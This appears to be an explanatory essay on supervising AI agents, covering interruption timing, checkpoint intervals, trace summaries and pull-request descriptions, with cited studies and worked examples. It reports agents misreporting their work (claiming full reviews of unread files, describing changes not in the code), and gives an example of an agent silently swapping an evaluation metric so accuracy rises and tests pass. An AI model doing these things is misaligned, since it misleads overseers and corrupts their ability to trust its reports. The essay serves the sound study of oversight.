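The evidence favours having the agent ask about the goal at the start, hold most later messages until the person pauses in her own work, and stop before steps that are hard or impossible to undo. Notices that don't pause the agent look promising for choices like the batch size, but the main experiment on them didn't measure how many errors people caught.

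### Five ways to handle the crash

| Design | What the agent does in the meantime | What the researcher needs on return |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate alert** | Stops | The question, the options and the cause of the crash |
| **Notice without a halt** | Halves the batch size and trains | The choice it made, what now depends on it and how to reverse it |
| **Periodic digest** | Carries on and adds the crash to an hourly list | The list, with choices that affect the result at the top |
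| **Bundled questions** | Does any work that doesn't depend on the answers, then stops | All the questions together, each with a suggested answer |
| **Scheduled checkpoint** | Works until the agreed point, saves its work and stops | The changes since the last checkpoint and a way back to it |

An agent that stops to ask a question loses time waiting, but the researcher can't miss the question because nothing happens until she answers. If the agent carries on instead, it avoids the wait but may use the saved time to build on a choice she would have rejected.

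### The cost of waiting and the cost of interrupting

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper on email first presented in 1999, set out a rule for this choice: interrupt when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the expected cost of the interruption. They count the loss only up to the moment when the person would have looked anyway. If it builds up at a constant rate, then

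value of an alert now = loss per minute × minutes until the person would look anyway

How much an interruption disrupts a person depends on what they are doing. A computer can only estimate that, so the rule averages the disruption over the person's possible activities.

Suppose an interruption takes 18 minutes of the researcher's time if she is concentrating and 2 minutes if she isn't. If both are equally likely, she loses 10 minutes on average. If the agent stops at 2:10 and waits for her, it will be idle for 40 minutes. When nobody needs the result soon, an hour of the agent's time might be worth a tenth as much as an hour of hers. The idle time is then equivalent to 4 minutes of her time, so the agent should wait. If she needs the accuracy for a meeting that evening, an hour of the agent's time might be worth as much as an hour of hers. The idle time is then equivalent to 40 minutes of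 her time, more than the 10 she would lose, so the agent should interrupt her.

Knowing what she is doing would improve the decision. With 4 minutes at stake, the alert is worth sending if she is free but not if she is concentrating.

The agent can also act on its best guess. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut did nothing, asked, or acted, depending on how likely the person was to want this help. Acting has a higher expected value than not acting when that probability is above a threshold.

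For the crash, the threshold depends heavily on when the researcher reads the notice. Suppose the training takes three hours, and she would either accept the smaller batch or move the job to a bigger machine. If the agent halves the batch size at once and she accepts the change, the result arrives 40 minutes sooner than if the agent had waited for her. If she objects when she sees the notice at 2:50, the agent loses perhaps 10 minutes undoing the change. Going ahead is then worthwhile if the chance she accepts is above 10/(10 + 40), or 20%.

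If she overlooks the notice until the run ends at 5:10, a rejected guess delays the correct result by 140 minutes compared with waiting. The threshold rises to 140/(140 + 40), or 78%. If she never notices, a wrong guess leaves her with a spoiled comparison, which the calculation doesn't account for because it counts only minutes saved or lost.

The rule also depends on the agent's estimate of the chance of an objection, which may be badly wrong. An agent that treats the batch size as a technical detail will put that chance near zero and may not mention the change.

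### Waiting for a pause in the person's work

In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey (2010) review experiments on how interruptions affect people. In one, people who received notifications in the middle of a task took up to 27% longer, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as anxious. In other studies, people took 10 to 25 minutes to recover and resume their earlier work.

An alert disrupts work for far longer than it takes to read, partly because people don't go straight back to their task. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. Email alerts interrupted their main tasks about four times an hour and instant messages about three times. Iqbal and Horvitz count the time a person spends preparing to leave the task, being away from it and getting back into it as part of the disruption. The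 time away can include visits to other programs unrelated to the alert.

How much a call disrupts a person depends on when it arrives. A breakpoint is a moment when a person moves from one unit of work to the next, for example from editing code to running it. Iqbal and Bailey report that when notifications arrived at breakpoints, people resumed their tasks faster and felt less frustrated, and that larger breakpoints helped more. They picked the breakpoints by hand in those experiments, but their program, Oasis, finds them by monitoring what the person does on the computer.

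Someone absorbed in a problem may not reach a breakpoint for a long time, so a system needs a limit on how long it holds a message. Under bounded deferral, it delivers the message when the person is free or after a set maximum delay, whichever comes first. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, examined 4,803 busy periods of 113 colleagues, which lasted 43 seconds on average. They also calculated that, over a week of two people's email, a four-minute limit would have cut alerts during busy periods from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other.

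Those figures probably overstate how well the method works. The participants defined "busy" with rules about signs such as computer activity and nearby conversation, but a person can be thinking hard when neither is present. Still, the delay is a small loss. If an agent hour is worth a tenth of a human hour, four idle agent minutes are worth 24 seconds of the researcher's time.

Switching alerts off altogether is less attractive. Iqbal and Bailey cite *Notifications and Awareness* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2010), a field study in which people preferred keeping their email alerts, despite the interruptions, to checking for messages by hand. But *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) warns that users will quickly discard an aid that alerts them every second.

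Digests reduce interruptions by grouping messages. The rule of Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel compares the total value of the messages with the burden of a single interruption, which grows somewhat as the list gets longer. Suppose five messages are worth 3 minutes each, an interruption for one message takes 10 minutes, and an interruption for all five takes 12. Sending one message alone loses the person 7 minutes, but sending all five together saves 3.

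This works for news that can wait, such as a note that the tests have passed. It works badly for the crash, because the agent could train with the wrong batch size for most of an hour before the researcher sees the list. She might also skim past the crash report, as with batched approvals.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent gets missing information late. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs with four models, using 84 task variants whose instructions left something out. In each run, a message supplied the missing information after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally needed. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results show only the effect of timing.

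The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two kinds of missing information: the goal and the data to use.

| When the information arrived | Goal, tool-use tasks | Data, tool-use tasks | Goal, software bugs | Data, software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In the instructions** | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| **After 10%** | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| **After 30%** | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
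| **After 50%** | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| **After 70%** | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| **After 90%** | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| **Never** | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal helped a great deal when it came 10% of the way through a run, but not at all by 70%. For answers about data, most of the gain had gone by 30%, which suggests a faster decline than Gulati and colleagues describe. They conclude that these answers stay useful until about the halfway point. On the software bugs, even the latest answers helped, contrary to their claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

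Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so some of the variation is probably due to chance. Some of the software tasks also needed only one action, which put all five messages at the same point and made timing look less important than it is. In a third group of tasks, which took place in a simulated office, agents usually failed even with full instructions, and timing made little difference.

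Bundled questions should therefore come early. At the start, the researcher still has the task in mind, and one interruption covers everything. The Excel users who answered most of the agent's questions before planning seem to have found this acceptable. But if the agent collects questions during the run, the first has to wait for the last. If it becomes unsure of the goal 20% of the way through and doesn't ask until 50%, the answer may come too late to help.

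The bundle could also cover what the agent may change if the training fails, which would set the same kind of limit as a rule in the plan.

The models in the study asked late or not at all when they could decide for themselves. Each model ran 100 office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude 50%. Asking more often did not guarantee success, since GPT-5.2 successfully completed only 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%, though the two models also differ in other ways. All three models now have successors, which may choose better moments to ask.

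### Notices that leave the agent running

If an agent reports its decisions as it makes them, a person can object early without the agent having to stop and ask. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this called Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. While the agent works, a second model reads its reasoning and output and lists decisions the instructions left open, such as the formula an app uses to calculate how many dishes a party needs. The panel also suggests ideas and answers questions about the run, but it can't change the agent's work.

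Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web apps. The typical wait was a little over a minute. With Sidecar, people spent 13% of the waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it, and they reported feeling less scattered.

Six participants found unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them realised partway through what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared.

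The extra involvement took effort. Participants gave mental demand a median rating of 5 out of 7 with Sidecar and 2.5 without it. One described being stuck in a loop, with each new suggestion arriving before they had dealt with the last. A designer had no use for the decisions about algorithms they saw, but would have liked to know where the agent got its fonts and spacing. Similarly, a notice about the batch size wouldn't help someone who didn't know why it mattered.

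It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the notices, because Sidecar combined them with a chat and a stream of ideas. Pu and colleagues planted no errors, so they couldn't count the bad decisions that people overlooked. Many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main chat, which could make an error harder to notice if the panel didn't list it. A panel that people benefit from watching also suits a one-minute wait much better than a three-hour training run.

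### How often people interrupt and agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in everyday use of Claude Code. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds, so most waits were too short for a digest or a checkpoint. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

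People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude run without any approvals about twice as often, in over 40% of sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

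The number of interruptions is a poor measure of errors caught, because people also interrupt for other reasons. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% came when the person had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If those shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct Claude or supply context in about 3% of turns, but the study can't show how often they should have.

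Some errors are easy to spot while the agent works. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, one user asked for a change to a README file (a project's introductory notes) and saw the agent start running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The halved batch size would be much harder to notice at a glance.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), then to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%). Another 12% of stops were for missing passwords or access, which an agent could often request before the person leaves. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong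 moments.

### Saved states and small units

A scheduled checkpoint doesn't rely on the agent to recognise that a decision matters. The researcher sees the work at an agreed point, whether or not the agent has a question. For the email sorter, she might ask for three checkpoints:

- the corrected split, with the project's tests passing
- the training settings and a short trial run
- the full run and its accuracy

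Each checkpoint shows only the changes since the last one. If the trial run crashes and the agent halves the batch size, that change is one of very few lines in the second checkpoint, instead of one of thirty-odd in the final diff. The supervisor can return to the first checkpoint, keep the corrected split and restart the training on a bigger machine. If the agent had saved both changes together, someone would first have to separate the corrected split from the smaller batch size.

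A useful saved state includes the code, the settings, the version of the data and any partly trained model. The agent's conversation should go back to the same point, or at least include a note about the rollback. Otherwise the agent may continue from messages about an attempt that has been undone. Like other ways of undoing an agent's work, restoring a saved state can't take back an email or recover files deleted outside the saved folders.

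Horvitz gives a reason to keep the units small. When a program is unsure what a person wants, doing less but doing it correctly gives them something to build on and saves them from having to undo a lot of work. If LookOut couldn't tell the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the agent could hand over the corrected split with its tests and leave the memory problem open.

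An agent can keep working in a separate copy while the researcher reviews a checkpoint, then discard the new work if she objects. This makes much more sense when the next step is short than when it is a three-hour run.

### How far apart to put the checkpoints

Frequent reviews take up the person's time, and infrequent ones let the agent waste more work after an error. A simple calculation balances the two. Suppose that:

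- a review costs *c* hours of the person's time
- errors arrive at a rate of *r* per agent hour
- an agent hour is worth *w* human hours
- the person reviews the work every *T* agent hours

The reviews cost *c*/*T* human hours per agent hour. An error is equally likely at any point between two reviews, so on average it spoils the work of half an interval, *T*/2 hours. The wasted work therefore costs *rwT*/2 per agent hour, and the total is

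*c*/*T* + *rwT*/2

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rw*))

With six-minute reviews (*c* = 0.1) and one error every five hours (*r* = 0.2), the best interval between reviews is 1 hour if an agent hour is worth as much as a human hour. If an agent hour is worth a tenth as much, the best interval is 3.2 hours.

| Change to the example | Interval if *w* = 1 | Interval if *w* = 0.1 |
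|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 3.2 hours |
| Each review also costs 15 minutes of recovery | 1.9 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Errors are four times as frequent | 30 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Each review has an even chance of finding each remaining error | 35 minutes | 1.8 hours |

The interval doesn't have to be exact. In the basic example with *w* = 1, hourly reviews result in a total of 12 minutes lost per agent hour. Reviewing twice as often or half as often raises that to 15.

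The formula assumes that every review finds the error, that the agent then fixes it, and that the only harm is wasted agent time. It also leaves out the agent's idle time during reviews. If two errors fall in the same interval, it counts some of the wasted time twice. Correcting the double counting hardly changes the one-hour interval but lengthens the 3.2-hour interval to about 4.1 hours. Reading time that is proportional to the amount of work doesn't affect the interval, because the person reads the same total however often they review.

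Some evidence suggests that agents waste more actions the later they receive missing information. In simulated office tasks by Gulati and colleagues, an agent that received the information after 10% of the task had wasted no actions. When it received the information after 90%, up to 22% of its earlier actions were ones it wouldn't have taken with full instructions.

The assumption of a constant error rate is less realistic. Misunderstandings of the goal happen early, so the first interval should probably be shorter than the rest. The amount at stake also varies from hour to hour, so the researcher would do better to review the settings just before the long training run than at a fixed time during it.

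The most doubtful assumption is that reviews find errors. In the last row of the table, a review misses half of them, but the calculation still assumes that the next review has a fresh chance to find the rest. That is optimistic when each checkpoint shows only new changes. If the researcher approves the checkpoint with the halved batch size, more frequent reviews won't help her, because later diffs won't contain that line. She would have to review the whole change at the end to have another chance of catching it.

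## How should a record of the agent's steps be summarised?

A researcher is unlikely to read the whole trace of her agent's work, however often she reviews it. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers how they review their agents' output. Thirteen said they skim it and concentrate on whatever looks important, and only two said they read it from beginning to end.

Many people therefore rely on the agent's own closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logs of real coding sessions and found that the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. The share was much the same whether or not a person later had to correct the work. A message can reasonably leave out most actions, since many are as routine as opening a file, but someone who reads only the message can't tell whether the missing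 actions were routine.

The most promising alternative so far is a list of what the task required and what the agent assumed, with links to the relevant steps. It seems to help people navigate a long run. In a controlled test, however, people caught the same number of wrong answers with the list as with the full trace, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

### An estimated ticket price

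That test is the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used traces from Magentic-UI, the prototype with editable plans.

In the first study, people worked with the full trace, which consisted of the plan, a description of every action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots of the browser and a final answer. They ran three tasks side by side: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, listing a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the attempts people completed, one of nine went wrong on the pizza task, five of ten on the recipe task, and ten of twelve on the aquarium task.

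The aquarium task looks easy. The agent has to work out how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying passes instead of tickets for four visits in a year. It has to find the ticket prices, add up the four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. Suppose the two-year-old gets in free, an adult ticket costs $35, a child's ticket costs $25, and the passes cost $250 in total. Four visits cost 4 × (35 + 35 + 25) = $380, so the passes save $130.

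With these invented prices, small choices along the way change the answer a good deal:

| What the agent does | Saving in the final answer |
|---|---|
| Uses the listed prices for the right day | $130 |
| Can't find the child's price and estimates $20 | $110 |
| Uses a day when every ticket is $4 cheaper | $82 |
| Applies a residents' discount of $5 a ticket | $70 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so checking the sum would not reveal a problem.

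In the study, the agent estimated the child's price in six attempts because it couldn't find the real one. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, use the highest price, or count only weekends. Two people learned that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless the person had specified something else, so a stricter count would have found more errors.

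The ten wrong results reflect the agent's weakness as well as people's inattention. The estimated price gives a better idea of how often people catch errors, and they caught three out of six there.

Even a careful reader could be misled when the trace itself was wrong. In the failed pizza attempt, a participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two, which could be seen only in the browser. Even an accurate summary of that trace would have repeated the mistake.

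Participants who noticed a problem didn't always act on it. One saw that the agent was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

### A flowchart, a cited account and a checklist

Participants found the full trace wordy and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter versions. For the aquarium task, they could look like this:

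| Design | What the reader sees | How the estimated price could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Flowchart** | Boxes for the main actions, joined by arrows | "Find the child's price" is a box like any other |
| **Cited account** | A short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that open screenshots | The sentence reads smoothly, and the reader doesn't open the link |
| **Requirements and assumptions** | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, then a list of choices the agent made | The trace reports the price as found, so the item has a tick |

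The second study had 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first. They imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct, or replied that they had too little information. Each design came with highlighted screenshots, and participants could still consult the full trace.

| | Wrong answers detected | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers | Average time on all answers |
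|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowchart** | 39% | 92% | 427 s | 391 s |
| **Cited account** | 52% | 83% | 294 s | 390 s |
| **Requirements and assumptions** | 65% | 100% | 542 s | 525 s |

There is only weak evidence that the list is the best design. The detection rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, and each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. For example, people using the flowchart judged a selection of Yellowstone hikes that parents had recommended, while people using the list judged which gyms were within five miles of a museum in West Virginia. If a gym outside the limit is easier to spot than a hike without enough recommendations, the list would have scored higher even if it was no better.

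The scoring also favoured the cited account. Each design had two wrong answers. "Insufficient information" counted as a correct response to both of them for the cited account, but to only one for each of the other designs.

The list also took the most time, which may be why people found more with it. They spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer but had estimated that doing such a task themselves would take about seven, so the list may not have saved them any work. The comparison is rough because the nine minutes include thinking aloud and the scale for the estimates stopped at "10+".

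People's preferences are a poor guide here. On average, they liked the list and the cited account best and the full trace least. But when eight of them ranked the designs by how well they would support checking, the full trace came first. Individual rankings varied widely.

### The same catch rate with more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them. The interface also included a short account with citations, but most participants ignored it.

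Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. This time the order and the pairing of tasks with interfaces were balanced.

The published percentages and averages imply the counts in this table:

| | Full trace | Full trace with linked list |
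|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgments** | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| **Wrong answers caught** | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| **Right answers accepted** | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| **Average time to catch a wrong answer** | 271 s | 230 s |
| **Confidence when accepting a right answer** | 5.0 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 |
| **Confidence when accepting a wrong answer** | 3.6 out of 7 | 4.8 out of 7 |

The catch rate was therefore 54% with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when they used the plain trace.

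The confidence scores are more worrying. With the plain trace, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but with the linked list they were about equally confident in both cases.

With only 12 participants, all of these effects are uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express each difference in units of the typical spread between answers, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large:

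| Effect of the linked list | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| **Time to catch a wrong answer** | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| **Confidence when accepting a wrong answer** | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The list could have made people anything from moderately less accurate to much more accurate, and it may have saved no time. The interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes zero, and it rests on 11 missed errors per interface, some of them missed by the same people. I would treat the false confidence as a serious warning that needs to be tested in a larger study.

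The setting may also have hidden a real difference in accuracy. Participants could use the web, so many did the task themselves, which would even out the results. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. If people rely more on the interface at work, its strengths and weaknesses should both matter more.

### Reasonable steps and green check marks

In the second study, six people explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. They may well have been right about the process. Opening the ticket page, finding the prices and adding them up is a sensible way to do the aquarium task, and the agent follows much the same steps whether it finds the child's price or guesses it.

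Reasonable-looking steps are weak evidence of a correct answer. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the steps look reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and 85% of runs with wrong ones. A reader who sees reasonable steps should lower their estimate of the chance of an error only from 50% to 47%. A note that the agent couldn't find a price it needed would be far more informative. If such a note appears in 5% of right runs and 50% of wrong ones, seeing it should raise the estimate from 50% to 91%.

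Green check marks can mislead in a similar way. In both studies of summaries, the marks were based on the trace, so if the trace wrongly showed that the agent had met a requirement, the list did too. A green mark meant that the agent had reported the requirement as done, but a reader could easily think someone had checked it. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" because of the marks. Another expected to check a few of the requirements and still found it reassuring to have them all. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the marks contributed to the false confidence, but they didn't test the list without the marks.

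People also tended to check whatever was easiest, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. For the aquarium, they would confirm that 4 × 90 is 360 without asking where the 90 came from.

A larger experiment gives some support to the idea that a convincing account makes people less critical. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a model's answers to difficult science and maths problems, half of them wrong. There were five groups of 25, and each saw a different kind of explanation or none:

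| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 60% | 54% |
| **The model's reasoning** | 75% | 54% |
| **A summary of the reasoning** | 66% | 51% |
| **Arguments that the answer is right** | 74% | 58% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. But in their results, the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Their conclusion fits the results for one-sided arguments better. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the seven-point drop with arguments on both sides could be due to chance.

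In one study, when people rated the model's reasoning as helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of those were wrong. A summary that users rate as helpful may therefore reassure them without helping them notice errors.

### Why people still need the process

Removing the steps from the summary would be a mistake. In the second study, people opened the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited account. One participant said that the list left the context "very torn apart". Another found the cited account hard to check because it could present steps out of order, and wanted to spot an early error first because it would make everything after it unreliable. For example, if the agent had opened the wrong aquarium's website, a list might show five separate prices that all looked fine.

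Users who know the steps can also notice when one is missing. A participant looking at the Yellowstone hikes noticed that the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the writers had children. The steps the agent did take gave no sign of a problem.

Atlas, a tool by Suh and colleagues, draws a long research run as a tree of the directions that the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and links each direction to the files it produced. The tree also shows what the agent decided not to do, which a flowchart mostly leaves out.

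The same 14 researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat and file viewer. Both interfaces contained the full transcript, including the rejected directions. Median workload on the NASA-TLX was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with the ordinary viewer. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, but three preferred the ordinary viewer for keeping track of where they were.

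These results are ratings, and people who were only more confident could have given the same ones. But when six of the researchers used Atlas on their own work for about a week, one of them used it to find an error. The chat summary had suggested that an experiment ran successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

### Links to evidence and lists of gaps

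A summary can be short and still let the reader reach the details if each statement links to the step that supports it. The trace often contains what the reader needs. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure happened. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it, so about 63% of all failed runs contained an unused warning.

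A link helps only if it leads to that warning. Links chosen to support a statement will usually lead to the page the agent relied on, which may look convincing. One participant in the second study said, "We can only validate by the path they go through." Several people also left screenshots unopened when more than one supported the same point. A link to the strongest evidence against the answer might help more than another link supporting it, but neither study of summaries tested this.

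Summaries should also list what the agent failed to find and what it never looked at. One participant ranked the list of requirements first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs conveyed more confidence than the run justified.

Agents don't reliably report what they skipped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviews that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, because they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. It would be safer for the system to compare the required files with the log of files the agent opened. This check is easy for files but much harder for questions such as whether a better source existed.

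For the aquarium, a summary along these lines could be quite short:

| Needed for the answer | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Child's ticket price** | Not found. The agent used $20. | None |
| **Day of the visits** | Not specified. The agent used Monday prices. | Price calendar |
| **Residents' discount** | Not checked | None |
| **Adult ticket price** | Found: $35 | Ticket page |
| **Price of the passes** | Found: $250 | Membership page |

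The summary lists the gaps first and uses no green marks. "Found" with a link implies less than a check mark, because it prompts the reader to look at the page. Participants made similar suggestions, such as highlighting unverified requirements and putting the most important assumptions at the top.

A list like this can only cover requirements that someone thought of. For the email sorter, the most useful line would be "Same training settings as the old run: contradicted", with a link to the crash, but it would appear only if the researcher or the system had made equal settings a requirement. Several participants wanted to edit the requirements themselves. Editing them before the run would have given the researcher a chance to add the equal-settings requirement.

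### When software makes the annotations

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand. A product would have to generate them automatically and would probably make mistakes that the study's participants didn't see. Finding assumptions may be the hardest part. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for it.

A model that judges whether an agent's statements are true can accept far too many of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model compare statements in agents' reports with the log, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 statements that a human reader found unsupported. They dropped the measure from their analysis. A list for reviewers would have shown green check marks next to those 37 unsupported statements.

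More careful design can produce better results. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether web agents have completed their tasks. The system writes the requirements from the task before seeing what the agent did. When a single model call both wrote and graded the requirements, it tended to choose ones that the agent had met. For each requirement, the system then picks the most relevant screenshots and treats them as stronger evidence than the agent's account. That rule might have caught the missing item in the pizza order.

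Earlier versions also added requirements that nobody had asked for. When the task was to find a concert and some songs by the artists, the list required ticket information. Such items give the reviewer more to read and can make a good result look like a failure.

On two sets of runs that people had judged, the finished system passed only 1% and 8% of the failed runs, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails at 20. At the less favourable rates, the system would reject about 43 of the runs. A person who reviewed only those would skip more than half of the reviewing and miss one or two failures, but about 25 of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms.

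After seeing the system's explanations, human judges also revised about 17% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. One judge had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the right filters. The system's explanation identified a cheaper car still visible in the results. Rosset and colleagues had no independent answers to check the revised verdicts against, so some judges may have deferred to the system, though the judge in the Porsche case could confirm the cheaper car by looking at the screenshot.

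## How can a summary of changes reveal the agent's own decisions?

A reviewer can use the trace to learn how the agent worked. Before accepting a pull request, they also need to know what the code will do differently and which of those differences nobody requested. The agent's note at the top of a pull request mostly covers whether the work succeeded. It would be more useful if it also listed, separately, the choices the request left to the agent. However, no published experiment seems to have tested whether such a list helps people find errors, and the AI models that could write it still miss many important choices.

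### A changed metric that passes every test

Suppose the researcher replaces her email sorter with a language model that writes a topic for each email. Her evaluation script counts a topic as correct only if it exactly matches the one a person chose. She asks an agent to make the script work with the new model.

The agent notices that the model sometimes writes "Refund" where the person wrote "Refunds". It replaces exact matching with semantic similarity, a score from 0 to 1 for how close two phrases are in meaning, and counts any topic that scores at least 0.8 as correct. The existing tests all pass because they compare only identical or unrelated topics, which both methods handle the same way. The note on the pull request reads "Evaluation script works with the new model. All tests pass, accuracy 90%."

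Every statement in the note is true, but "accuracy" no longer means what it did. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* uses the same change of metric to illustrate a decision that a user never sees. A structured summary could reveal it, with each entry in the last column linking to the diff or a log:

| | Summary | Link |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Make the evaluation script work with the new model | Request |
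| **Changed behaviour** | Before: a topic had to match exactly. Now: a similarity of 0.8 is enough. | `evaluate.py`, lines 41–58 |
| **Choices you did not specify** | Replacing exact matching, and setting the threshold at 0.8 | `evaluate.py`, lines 12 and 47 |
| **Evidence** | On the same 1,000 emails, the old method gives 84% and the new one 90%. | Comparison log |
| **Tests run** | All 12 existing tests pass. None compares two topics with similar meanings. | Test log |
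| **Not checked** | The 60 answers that only the new method accepts | List of answers |

The researcher opens the list of 60 answers. In 25 of them, the topics differ only by a plural ending. In the other 35, the model confused "Order change" with "Order cancellation", which go to different teams. She can get the correct accuracy, 86.5%, by asking the agent to restore exact matching but ignore plurals.

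As with approval requests, software can supply most of this without relying on the agent's account, for example by running the old and new scripts on the same emails. The list of unspecified choices is harder to produce, because even a small change involves dozens of choices, most of which don't matter to the user.

### How often descriptions match the code

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. Its automatic score checks whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions are the ones that changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. In a human-labelled sample, the score caught 55% of the serious mismatches, so the true rate could be higher. The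 note about the evaluation script would probably pass, since it is short, on topic and about the right file.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45%, the agent claimed changes that weren't in the code. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% were placeholders or incomplete.

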